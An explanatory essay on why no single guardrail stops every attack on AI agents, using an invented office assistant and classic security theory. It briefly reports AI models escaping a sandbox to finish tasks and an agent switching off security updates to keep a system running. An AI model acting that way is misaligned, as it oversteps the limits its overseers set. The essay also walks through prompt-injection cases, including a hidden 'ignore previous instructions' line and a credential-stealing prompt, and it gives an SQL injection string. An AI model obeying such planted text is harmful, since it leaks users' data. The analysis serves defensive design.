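# Why no single security control stops every attack, and how to document the limits of an AI agent guardrail

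## Attack classes, guardrails and security boundaries

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and takes actions through tools such as a shell (the program that runs typed commands on a computer), an email account or a database. A chatbot's reader decides whether to act on its advice, but an agent can delete a file or send money itself. Companies that use agents therefore add guardrails, which are controls outside the agent's own task logic that check, limit or block what the agent reads, says or does. A guardrail may be a filter, a permission rule, a locked-down computer or a person who can refuse an action. Each guardrail stops only some attacks, so anyone who relies on one needs to know which attacks it stops and which it misses.

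### How a tool call reaches the outside world

Suppose a firm runs an office assistant of this sort. The assistant reads mail sent to the firm's customer address, looks up customers in a database and posts messages to the staff's team chat. It cannot send email. Employees of an outside delivery company can read one of the chat channels.

The language model inside the assistant can do none of these things directly. It produces text, and other software carries out the actions. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, states: "The model never runs anything on its own." *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the software that equips it with tools. Developers often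 call that software the harness.

Suppose a customer emails to ask where a parcel is. The harness sends the model one text containing the firm's standing instructions, the customer's email and a description of each tool and its inputs. The model replies with a structured request to run the customer lookup with the customer's email address. The harness runs the query under the firm's database credential, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The model may then request a post to the team chat with the delivery date. The loop continues until the model replies without requesting a tool.

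A request is only text until the harness acts on it, and until then a program or a person can refuse it. Text going into the model is more of a concern, because the customer's email and the database result enter the same stream as the firm's own instructions.

Some calls never pass through the firm's software. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and usually reports what ran to the firm's program only afterward. By then, a check that the firm built into its own harness is too late to block the call.

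*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides the loop more finely, into eight stages from reading the task to reviewing the result. Across the 274 papers surveyed, most attacks targeted the stages in which the model reasons and picks its next action.

### Where a guardrail can sit

The path offers five places for a guardrail.

| Place | What the guardrail does there | Example on the office assistant |
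|---|---|---|
| Input | Checks text before the model reads it | A filter scans emails and database results for hidden instructions |
| Model | Changes what the model tends to do | Training and standing instructions steer the model away from obeying orders in emails |
| Proposed action | Checks a request before any program runs it | A rule refuses database queries that cover more than one customer |
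| Execution environment | Limits what the running program can reach | The operating system blocks every network address except those of the database and the chat |
| Human approver | Puts the request in front of a person | A clerk confirms each post to the channel that the delivery company reads |

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, counts tool results and stored memory as input, as well as the opening message, so an input guardrail under this definition applies on every turn of the loop. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends controls at all points where information enters or leaves the system.

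Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* distinguishes controls in the model, such as training and instructions, which shape what an agent tends to do, from controls in the environment, which determine what it can do. The usual environmental controls are a sandbox, which limits the files, processes and networks a program can reach, and egress control, which restricts the outside destinations a program may send data to. If a password never enters the sandbox, nothing inside can leak it, whether through an attacker, a careless user or the model. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a harness does not provide this isolation by itself, so somebody has to build it around the harness.

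The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025), part of a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that applications show the user the call's inputs before sending it. These are recommendations, and the protocol leaves interface design to each developer. Two products can therefore implement the same protocol even if one requires user approval for every call and the other for none.

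OpenAI's list of placements includes monitoring, which detects unsafe activity so that staff can intervene. On the office assistant, monitoring might reveal a leaked customer list a minute after the delivery company's employees had read it. Monitoring is useful, but the table omits it because it comes after the action.

### Five attacks, and one danger without an attacker

An attack class is a group of attacks that use the same route or weakness. Five of them bear on the office assistant.

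Prompt injection places instructions in text the agent reads, so that the agent acts for the attacker instead of its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. This is possible because a language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instruction and the rest as data. To attack the office assistant this way, an outsider needs only its email address. A complaint about a late parcel could include a paragraph in white type telling the assistant to look up every customer in the region and post the list to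 the delivery channel. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, the planted text may remain in them and keep influencing the assistant for weeks. *AgentWard* (2026), a proposed security architecture for agents, treats this persistence as a separate problem.

The next danger is a malicious or careless user. A salesperson about to join a competitor might ask for the full client list, or a clerk might ask the assistant to post all unpaid accounts in "the usual channel", forgetting who reads it. Both users are entitled to give the assistant instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an insider who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the evidence because its permissions allow it.

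Some real incidents have features of both classes. In February 2026, during an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a ready-made prompt for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step had the agent read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic counts this as prompt injection because the attacker wrote the prompt. But a guardrail that looks for instructions from third parties would treat it as an ordinary request from a legitimate user.

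An attacker can use a stolen credential without involving the model. Agents prove their identity to other services with secret keys or tokens, which thieves get hold of when a firm never changes them, shares them among several agents or stores them badly. Someone who copies the office assistant's database key can query the customer records from a laptop at home, without sending an email, giving the model anything to read or triggering a request for a clerk's approval.

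A compromised tool or software package gives an attacker control of part of the assistant. For example, the connector that posts to the team chat might be a free package whose latest version also copies every message to a stranger's server. Inspecting a tool before installation gives limited protection when it runs on someone else's machine because, as Anthropic notes, its operator can change it at any time after approval. Even a minor tool can lead to a large loss. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to a purchasing agent, inherits the agent's broad permissions and approves payments without setting off an alert.

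The last of the five is tampering with the guardrail's own configuration. An intruder who can edit the list of approved chat channels does not need to trick the check that reads it. Claude Code had a real vulnerability with a slightly different mechanism. The program prompts users to confirm that they trust a project folder, but it used to read the folder's settings file before showing the prompt, so an attacker could put a command in that file and it would run at start-up, before the prompt appeared. Anthropic learned of three flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026, and fixed them by delaying reading project settings until the user has agreed.

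These five leave out harmful actions that the model takes without anyone asking for them. If the office assistant is told to find out quickly why a parcel is late, it might post the customer's whole record, including payment details, where the delivery company will see it, even though no one planted an instruction or meant harm. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish a task.

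NIST counts harmful behaviour by an uncompromised model among the attacks, even though there is no attacker, because it can still threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data, meaning whether the data stays secret, correct and accessible to those who need it. Security exists to protect those properties, and a leak of payment details harms the customer whether or not anyone intended it. The remedies also overlap. For example, a rule that keeps payment details out of the delivery channel works the same way whatever prompted the post. An attacker can deliberately look for a guardrail's weak spot, while a model that has misread its task is usually just making a mistake. This difference is less reassuring as models improve because, according to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write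 down.

### Threat models, boundaries and what remains

A threat model states what is protected, from whom, and what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. *Your Security Plan*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, uses a house as an example. The owner asks what is worth protecting (jewellery, passports) and from whom (burglars, roommates, guests), then how likely a loss is and how bad it would be. The owner uses the answers to decide what to buy. A better front-door lock makes sense against burglars but won't stop a roommate, who has the key. For the office assistant, the thing to protect might be the customer records, and the assumed attacker might be an outsider who can send any email but has no password. A guardrail that works well under that assumption may do nothing to stop the departing salesperson.

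A security boundary is a separation between parts of a system with different levels of trust, which the maker promises to uphold and to repair if someone breaks it. For example, a bank promises that customers in the hall cannot get through the vault wall, and it would fix the wall if one did. Microsoft publishes a list of the separations in Windows that it treats this way.

A best-effort control makes harm less likely but comes with no promise that it can't be bypassed, so a bypass doesn't count as a defect. The office assistant's filter, which scans emails for hidden instructions, is a best-effort control. The database's refusal to show the assistant any table outside the assistant's permissions could be a security boundary if the database's maker promises that it will hold. Because the distinction depends on that promise, two controls of similar strength can fall into different categories.

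Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the controls are in place, a definition close to NIST's glossary entry *residual risk*. A driver with good brakes, a seat belt and airbags can still get hurt. David C writes that system owners should expect some residual risk from prompt injection whatever product they buy, and that a language model may be the wrong tool if the system cannot tolerate that risk.

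### What the thesis claims

No single control eliminates every class of attack. Some controls can still eliminate a particular class, although the first claim is easily misread as denying this.

SQL injection shows why no single control stops every attack. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. If a web page asks for a name, an attacker can type a fragment of SQL instead, and a badly written program will paste it into its own command and run it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the typed value separately, so the database never treats the value as a command. David C considers this a proper fix for the root cause and notes that SQL injection is now rare on websites. Using these queries everywhere protects a firm against this whole class of attack, but not against a stolen database password or prompt injection. David C thinks there may never be an equivalent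 fix for prompt injection.

A control eliminates an attack class only if it stops every attack in that class. A filter that catches 99 injections in 100 may be well worth using, but it does not eliminate injection. The thesis is also about individual controls and leaves open how much several of them can achieve together. It depends on the list of threats as well. One control could be enough for a firm that cared only about SQL injection, but the office assistant faces six quite different threats. Even switching the assistant off would not deal with all of them, since a stolen copy of the database key would keep working until someone revoked it.

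Practitioners already act on a similar view. OpenAI tells companies that no single layer can determine that an action is safe, and the Australian Signals Directorate advises against relying on a single security mechanism. These recommendations come from experience and are not backed by proof. Shahriar and colleagues surveyed existing defences and found that no single strategy did well on all four of scalability, resistance to attackers, running cost and breadth of coverage. But a survey of existing defences can't rule out a better one in the future. That would take an argument that applies to any control.

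## Why every security control leaves gaps

Such an argument can start from what any control has to do. A control sits at one place, receives whatever information reaches that place, applies its rules, and then allows or refuses. It can stop an attack only if four things are true:

1. The attack passes through the control before it does harm.
2. What the control can see there differs between the attack and permitted use.
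3. The control's policy, meaning its rules about what to allow, covers the case.
4. The control is intact, and so is everything it trusts.

If any one of these four conditions fails, the attack gets through. Even a good rule doesn't help if the attack takes a route the control doesn't check, or if the control accepts a forged credential as real. To eliminate every attack class, a single control would have to meet all four conditions for every attack. Between 1972 and 1984, computer scientists concerned about shared mainframes and early networks described most of the ways these conditions can fail.

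### Routes around the control

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's plan for doing this safely. The plan relied on a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The panel required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

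Anderson thought that every commercial system of the day failed these requirements, and cited the HIS 635 mainframe as an example. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read a file or print a page, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. An attacker who could trick the operating system into fetching something could therefore bypass the check. Anderson explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) that this was partly because an operating system needs to reach all of a machine's memory in order to manage it, and most machines offered no convenient way to narrow that reach while it was working for one user.

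In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that a system check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. Claude Code once failed to do this at start-up, when it read a project's settings before asking the user to trust the project. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the answer may have changed. A harness that reuses a clerk's approval of a chat channel has this problem if someone from outside the firm has since joined the channel.

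Gaps of this kind are easy to miss because the control itself works. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a network at MIT that used a checksum (a short number computed from the data, which changes if the data does) to verify data on each hop between gateway computers. Programmers who knew about the checksum assumed that the network was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway began swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to repair them by hand from old printouts. The fault was accidental, but an attacker inside the gateway could have used the same gap.

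### Attacks that look like permitted use

An attack can also pass through a control while looking like ordinary business. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagines a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure that the program cannot send the data to the program's owner. Even if the system blocks all unauthorised access, the program still has to send its owner a bill, and a dishonest program can encode some of the data in it. The customer can restrict the form of bills until each one can leak only a few bits or tens of bits, but preventing the leak entirely takes much stronger measures.

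In another of Lampson's examples, a program alternates between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and a second program on the same machine measures the changes in speed and decodes them as a message. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning a route that nobody intended for communication. A suitable code will get the message through reliably, though perhaps very slowly, however slight the effect on the machine's speed.

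Like the bill, the office assistant's chat posts have to be sent, and a post about a late parcel can also include a card number.

Total isolation would stop a program from leaking data, because the program could not call anything else, but it would also leave the program of little use. Lampson's more practical proposal was to let the customer fix in advance what goes into the bill and to make the operating system hold the program's speed to a set pattern. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much each channel carries. Lampson admitted that there is probably no rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, so the case for these measures assumes that a short list of examples is complete. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the ordinary channels with little overhead, but that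 closing the covert ones would slow the system unreasonably.

Sometimes the information that would expose a problem is held elsewhere in the system. A network can discard a message that it has sent twice by mistake. But if a user gets no answer and sends the same request again, the network treats the two requests as different messages, and only the application has the information needed to identify them as duplicates. Saltzer and colleagues generalised this into the end-to-end argument, which holds that some functions can be complete and correct only with information from the application at each end of the connection.

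Placing controls as close to the application as possible still leaves gaps, as the same paper's discussion of encryption shows. When an application encrypts its own messages, it can verify where they came from, and the data stays hidden all the way to the recipient. But this does not stop another, misbehaving program from sending out unencrypted data. Encrypting everything at the network level covers that program too, but the network cannot verify messages on the application's behalf. In general, a control lower in the system covers more of the traffic but has less information about what it means.

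### Cases that the policy leaves out

A rule can fail because nobody thought of the case. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that systems refuse access unless a rule permits it, because the designers of a large system will not have considered every object properly. With that default, a forgotten file stays inaccessible and somebody soon complains. If the system allows access by default, the file stays open, and nobody may notice because people don't normally try to open files that should be off limits to them.

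This is good advice, but somebody still has to write the permissions, and they can be too broad. The office assistant has to be able to post in the delivery company's channel. A rule that allows those posts also allows one with payment details in it, unless the rule also restricts what posts can contain.

Testing is a weak remedy because preventing all unauthorised use is, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "a negative kind of requirement". The assistant's developers can show that it can find a parcel by demonstrating it once, but to show that it can never leak a customer's record, they would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat. The Air Force panel had seen the results of "tiger teams", groups who tried to break into systems to test them. No known team had failed at the time, but Anderson thought that even a failed attempt would leave the security of the system unknown.

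### Damage to the control and to what it trusts

The last condition covers more than the control's own code. On the HIS 635, the operating system and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, any of which might contain a mistake that let an attacker take over. Nobody could test that much code completely, so the panel wanted the security-critical part to be small. The panel also worried about trap doors, hidden entrances that someone with access to the code adds deliberately. Manufacturers supplied and maintained the Air Force's operating systems, so the Air Force could not rule out a trap door in the software underneath its own controls. The panel therefore wanted people with security clearance to write the critical parts. It also wanted checks on the compilers, the programs that translate source code for the machine.

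Even a reference monitor mathematically proven correct would depend on assumptions. Anderson lists them: the system correctly identifies every user, somebody protects the building and the communication lines, and the hardware works. A thief with a stolen password can get past a monitor that is working correctly, because it checks the permissions of the password's owner.

The list also needs protection. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether someone called O'Hara could get access to a certain file. To answer, one has to check whether O'Hara is on the file's list, whether O'Hara can change the list, whether O'Hara can change who may change it, and so on. In the simple machine they use to explain protection, this chain ends in hardware that users' programs cannot alter. Real systems also have to end the chain somewhere, and whatever is at the end has to be trustworthy because nothing further checks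 it.

These texts show how controls fail, but they do not prove that every possible control must. Anderson's panel called its problem "neither hopeless nor solved", and expected a small, carefully built monitor to hold against the threat it was meant for. The results support the narrower claim that a control can be trusted against a stated threat under stated assumptions, and that its gaps lie outside that threat and those assumptions.

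### The office assistant's controls against its six threats

The table below shows how the five example controls from the previous section perform against the five attack classes and against harm that nobody asked for. "Some" means the control stops some cases and misses others. Every other entry gives the main reason the control fails: the attack takes another route, it looks like permitted use, or the attacker has tampered with the control.

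| Control | Prompt injection | Malicious or careless user | Stolen database key | Compromised chat connector | Edited guardrail settings | Harm nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on emails and database results | Some | Other route | Other route | Other route | Tampered with | Looks permitted |
| The model's training and standing instructions | Some | Some | Other route | Other route | Tampered with | Some |
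| Rule limiting each query to one customer | Some | Some | Other route | Other route | Tampered with | Some |
| Network block on all addresses except the database and the chat | Looks permitted | Looks permitted | Other route | Some | Tampered with | Looks permitted |
| Clerk's approval of posts to the delivery channel | Some | Some | Other route | Looks permitted | Tampered with | Some |

All five controls apply only to the assistant's connections to the outside world, so they would not stop a thief using a copied key from a laptop at home. The firm could move the one-customer rule into the database, where it would apply to the thief as well. This would be a real improvement, but the database could not tell the thief from the assistant because both present the same key, and the thief could still copy the records one customer at a time.

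Only the network block protects against the compromised connector. It applies to every connection from the assistant's computer, whichever program opens it, so it stops the connector from copying messages to a stranger's server. However, it checks only addresses, so if a planted instruction makes the assistant post a customer list in the delivery channel, the block allows it because the chat service is an approved address. The clerk might catch that post, because the clerk can read it and knows who is in the channel. But the clerk sees only requests for that one channel, and can't tell from a request whether the connector will copy it afterwards.

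The cells marked "Some" include failures where the policy left out the case, so no entry lists them separately. For example, the one-customer rule blocks a planted request for every customer in the region. But it doesn't cover payment details, so an assistant can post one customer's entire record without breaking the rule.

The column for edited settings has the same entry in every row. An intruder might shorten the list of channels that need approval, add an address to the network list, or rewrite the model's standing instructions, though this would not change its training. The firm should put the settings under an account that the assistant cannot use, but that account is another control with its own password and settings.

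A redesign could improve many of the table's cells, and someone who knew the firm might dispute a few. But to stop every attack in its row, a control would have to be present on every attack route, including the thief's laptop, have access to the clerk's knowledge of who reads what, and withstand tampering by anyone who can edit its settings. Nothing in the assistant's design meets all three conditions.

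The same pattern appears in other systems. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) gives the example of privacy leaks. Preventing a model from memorising its training data does not stop a search tool from giving users documents they should not see, and access rules on the search tool do not protect a password that a developer has put in the model's standing instructions.

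### A survey of where published defences are missing

One invented assistant is a small sample. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, tried to map the whole field using 116 papers published between 2021 and April 2026. The map has seven layers: the model itself, its planning, its memory, its tools, coordination between agents, the surrounding supply of packages and tool servers, and governance, which includes logging and accountability. It also has four time scales for how long an attack takes to do harm: immediate, later in the same session, in a later session, and unlimited. The last covers gradual drift in the agent's behaviour and triggers planted in training that may lie dormant indefinitely.

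This gives 28 combinations, and Chu found no defence for seven of them. Three concern the model, at every time scale except the immediate one. Two concern packages and tool servers, at the two longest time scales. The other two are the slowest attacks on tools and on coordination between agents.

An empty cell matters more if attacks for it already exist. Chu counts three such cells among the seven, but by the survey's own coding the number should probably be four. Elsewhere, the survey places six papers in another of the empty cells, the one for the slowest attacks on the model itself, and one of those papers tests eight ways of planting a backdoor.

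The exact figures are uncertain. Chu sorted all the papers alone and doesn't claim that any cell's count is accurate to better than one paper. The survey covers only published research, so it misses defences that companies use but have never written up. An empty cell therefore means only that Chu found no published defence, and someone may publish one later. The survey can also overstate coverage, because it counts a cell as covered if a defence merely claims to cover it. None of the ten test suites in the survey includes attacks that outlast a session, so claims of coverage for half the grid are untested.

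The covered cells are arguably better evidence that every control leaves gaps. Chu sorted the defences into 15 kinds and recorded a key limitation for each. Signing a tool's code shows who published it but not how it behaves. Signing messages between agents stops impostors, but an attacker who takes over a genuine agent can still send messages with valid signatures.

Chu also offers a formal result, called defence non-transferability. Suppose a defence *d* reads material only from layer *i*, an attack *a* places its payload only in a different layer *j*, and the two layers have no material in common. Then *d* receives the same input whether or not the attack takes place, so

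Pr(*d* raises an alarm, given *a*) = Pr(*d* raises an alarm, given no attack).

The proof is sound, but its conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions. It shows that a control cannot react to something that never affects its input. Real attacks often pass through several layers, as Chu acknowledges. An instruction that ends up in the assistant's memory may have arrived in an email, where the filter could have caught it.

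### Parameterised queries and the classes that a control can remove

Some controls, such as parameterised queries, leave no gap against the class of attack they address, which is the best objection to the claim that every control leaves gaps.

Suppose a website builds a database command by pasting a visitor's email address between the quotation marks in `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ''`. A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` turns the command into `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer. With a parameterised query, the website first sends `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = ?`. The database works out the structure of this command before it accepts the visitor's text, so it treats the text only as a value to search for. It looks for a customer whose email address is literally `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none.

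*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that better detection of malicious queries is not what solved SQL injection. The database never treats a value as a command, so it does not have to distinguish hostile values from honest ones. This rule does not interfere with legitimate use, because no honest customer needs an email address to act as a command.

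The difficulty was getting people to use the method everywhere, since a single forgotten query leaves a site open to attack. David C recounts that researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but that it peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had dealt with the risk. It took about a decade of breaches to get better defaults.

A control that removes a mechanism eliminates only the narrow class of attacks that depend on it. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that checking who users are, deciding what they may do and managing their sessions all remained hard after parameterised queries became universal.

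If prompt injection had a fix like this, the first column of the coverage table could have one full cell. David C, writing in December 2025, doubts that such a fix exists because a language model has nothing like the database's parser, which treats commands and values differently. Developers can train a model to prioritize its instructions, mark off untrusted text or scan for suspicious wording, but in his view these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

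David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its extensive privileges. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume that an attacker may be able to use any tool the model can call, and should limit the damage with ordinary software that does not depend on a model's judgement. One rule of thumb is that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is reading. Under this rule, the office assistant could look up a customer's parcels and little else while reading that customer's email.

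*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* is more hopeful and suggests that models might one day have separate channels for instructions and data. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes a step in that direction called ASIDE. As with SQL, the application labels some of the text as data. The software then applies a fixed rotation to the numbers that represent those tokens inside the model, so that data looks different from instructions at every point. The model still needs extra training to learn what the rotation means, and Red Hat regards the method as promising but imperfect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* concludes that the separation has to come from outside the model. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention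 is impossible in models that lack an enforced separation.

Better labels would help, but the two problems would still differ. A database never needs a customer's email address to change the command, whereas the office assistant reads emails to act on them. An outsider's email asking "Where is my parcel?" should lead to a database query, and one saying "I've moved, please tell the driver" should lead to a post in the delivery channel. Even if the model could identify with certainty which words came from the customer, something would still have to decide which of the customer's requests to carry out, because a rule that ignored all of them would prevent the assistant from doing its job.

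## What the impossibility proofs show and do not show

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have published proofs about what any control of a given kind can and cannot do. In 2026, news reports presented one such proof as showing that the right prompt can defeat any AI guardrail. Most of these proofs show only that a control cannot judge every case correctly. Such a control could still stop every attack if all its mistakes were refusals of harmless things.

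### Cohen's self-contradicting virus

Fred Cohen wrote an early computer virus in 1983 as an experiment for a security seminar. By his definition, a virus is any program that can infect others, meaning that it changes them so that they contain a copy of it, which may differ from the original. In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), he proved that no program can distinguish viruses from all other programs without error.

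The proof supposes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction. Call the detector D. Given the text of any program, D always finishes, returns either "virus" or "not a virus", and is always right. D is itself a program, so a programmer can put it inside another one. Cohen's program, CV, works as follows:

1. It runs D on the text of CV.
2. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program.
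3. If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing.

If D returns "virus", CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", CV infects another program, so it is a virus and D is wrong again. D has no other possible answer, so a perfect detector cannot exist. In the 1930s, Alan Turing used the same kind of argument, called a diagonal argument, to show that no program can work out in every case whether another program will ever stop.

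The proof rules out only a detector that catches every virus and never flags a harmless program. A detector that labels every program a virus will never miss one, but it will also flag every harmless program. Cohen was willing to accept some errors of both kinds in exchange for catching a large number of viruses.

Cohen also pointed out that a scanner can detect any particular virus. One of Cohen's example viruses put the line 1234567 at the top of every file it infected, so a scanner could look for that line. An attacker who knew about the scanner could change the line to 123456, and the defender would have to update the scanner.

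Watching what programs do instead of reading their code doesn't avoid the problem, because viruses use the same system services as legitimate programs. Even a compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under Cohen's definition. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) concludes that the only provably safe policy is isolation, where users share nothing, so a virus cannot spread between them. Few people would accept this, because they would lose the benefit of other people's work. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and recommends looking for methods that work well in practice.

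### Rules that a monitor can enforce

A control that can stop a program just before it does harm does not have to predict what the program will do. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules such a control can enforce. Schneider's monitor watches each step of a program and ends the program if the next step would break the rule. Firewalls, reference monitors, and harnesses that check each tool request before acting on it work this way.

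The monitor can observe only what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, which limits the rules it can enforce. Whether a run of the program breaks an enforceable rule must depend on that run alone, because the monitor cannot observe what would have happened in a different run. Every violation must become certain at a specific step. The rule also cannot allow later steps to make up for an earlier violation, because the program might stop before reaching them. Computer scientists call rules that meet these requirements safety properties, which amount to "this bad thing never happens".

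One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor ends the program when it tries to send a message. A similar rule could stop the office assistant from posting in the delivery channel after it has looked up a customer's payment details.

Some important rules are not safety properties. One is that posts must not reveal anything about payment details. Whether a post reveals a secret depends on whether the assistant would have written something different if the secret had been different, and observing a single run is not enough to determine that. Another is that every customer must eventually get an answer. An answer may still come no matter how long a customer has waited, so the monitor can never be certain of a violation. Setting a deadline turns this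 second rule into a safety property, but a monitor still can't enforce a deadline measured in seconds, because time keeps passing after the monitor ends the program.

A firm can often substitute a stricter rule that a monitor can enforce. If the assistant may not post anything after reading payment details, it cannot reveal them in a post. But this rule also blocks harmless posts about the same parcel. Schneider notes that, in the extreme case, a monitor can perfectly enforce a rule that forbids everything.

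Schneider's result also depends on the rule's terms matching what happens in the system. A monitor can enforce a ban on sending messages only if it recognises every way of sending one, and Schneider warned that some of those ways may be buried deep in the system.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to gates that check an agent's tool calls, using the example of an assistant that sends email and transfers money. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient is easy to enforce because the gate can add up the amounts. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients has the same logical form, but a fallible program has to judge whether an email contains personal information. Ray's exact guarantee assumes those judgements are correct.

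Ray also gives the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A simple gate can't enforce this rule even with perfect judgement. Once the gate lets a payment through, it cannot take the money back if no confirmation comes. If it refuses the payment, it may block a customer who was about to confirm. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived.

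### Programs that nobody can clear in advance

Some guardrails have to decide before anything runs, such as a gatekeeper that judges from the code whether to run a coding agent's script. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) lets the gatekeeper read the code and test it for as long as necessary, but requires every verdict to rest on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper considers three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden action, its published output must not depend on a secret, and it must eventually answer every request.

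An observer can confirm any violation of the first rule by watching the program run. If it performs the forbidden action at step 500, running it for 500 steps proves the violation. Confirming that a program complies is much harder. Imagine a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. The conjecture was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026, although nobody had found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. The program is safe exactly if the conjecture is true, so proving the program safe would prove the conjecture.

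A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would show that one program is safe, but the difficulty is general. For any computation, someone can write a program that runs it and performs the forbidden action if the computation finishes. The program is safe if and only if the computation never finishes. A method that could confirm that every safe program is safe could therefore identify every computation that never finishes, which Turing's result rules out.

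For confidentiality, Pérez-Acle compares what a program publishes when it receives two different secrets. Outputs that agree so far may still differ later, so agreement does not prove compliance. The gatekeeper also cannot confirm every leak, because when one run has published a line and the other has not, the silent run may have stopped for good or may only be slow. Similarly, the gatekeeper cannot confirm that a program follows or breaks the rule about answering requests. A program that has answered a thousand customers may keep the next one waiting forever, and a customer who has waited an hour may get an answer in the next minute.

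The table combines these results with Schneider's.

| Rule | Can finite evidence confirm every violation? | Can finite evidence confirm every compliant program? | Can a run-time monitor enforce exactly this rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No | Yes, if it sees the action coming and can stop it |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No | No |

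The top row shows the advantage of enforcing a rule while a program runs. A monitor can block the forbidden action without predicting whether the Goldbach program would ever attempt it.

Pérez-Acle's results apply to programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on how long they run. A coding agent's scripts can fit this description. The office assistant's request to look up one customer does not, because it is a short piece of structured text, and a rule can fully check how many customers it covers.

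### What a time limit costs

Real systems usually stop a program after a time limit. If the rules apply only to what happens before that limit, all three become checkable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the full time and watch what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper can always be right and always be much faster than this full run. The proof adapts Cohen's trick. For any gatekeeper, there is a short program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of the verdict. If the verdict comes early enough for the program to act on it, the verdict is wrong.

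Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight simple gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the full time limit was right at every limit. The other seven were wrong at every limit, including one that simulated the program for half the time limit and one that looked for the forbidden command in the code. Another of the seven forbade everything, but its mistake was harmless because the program written against it did nothing when it received the verdict "forbidden".

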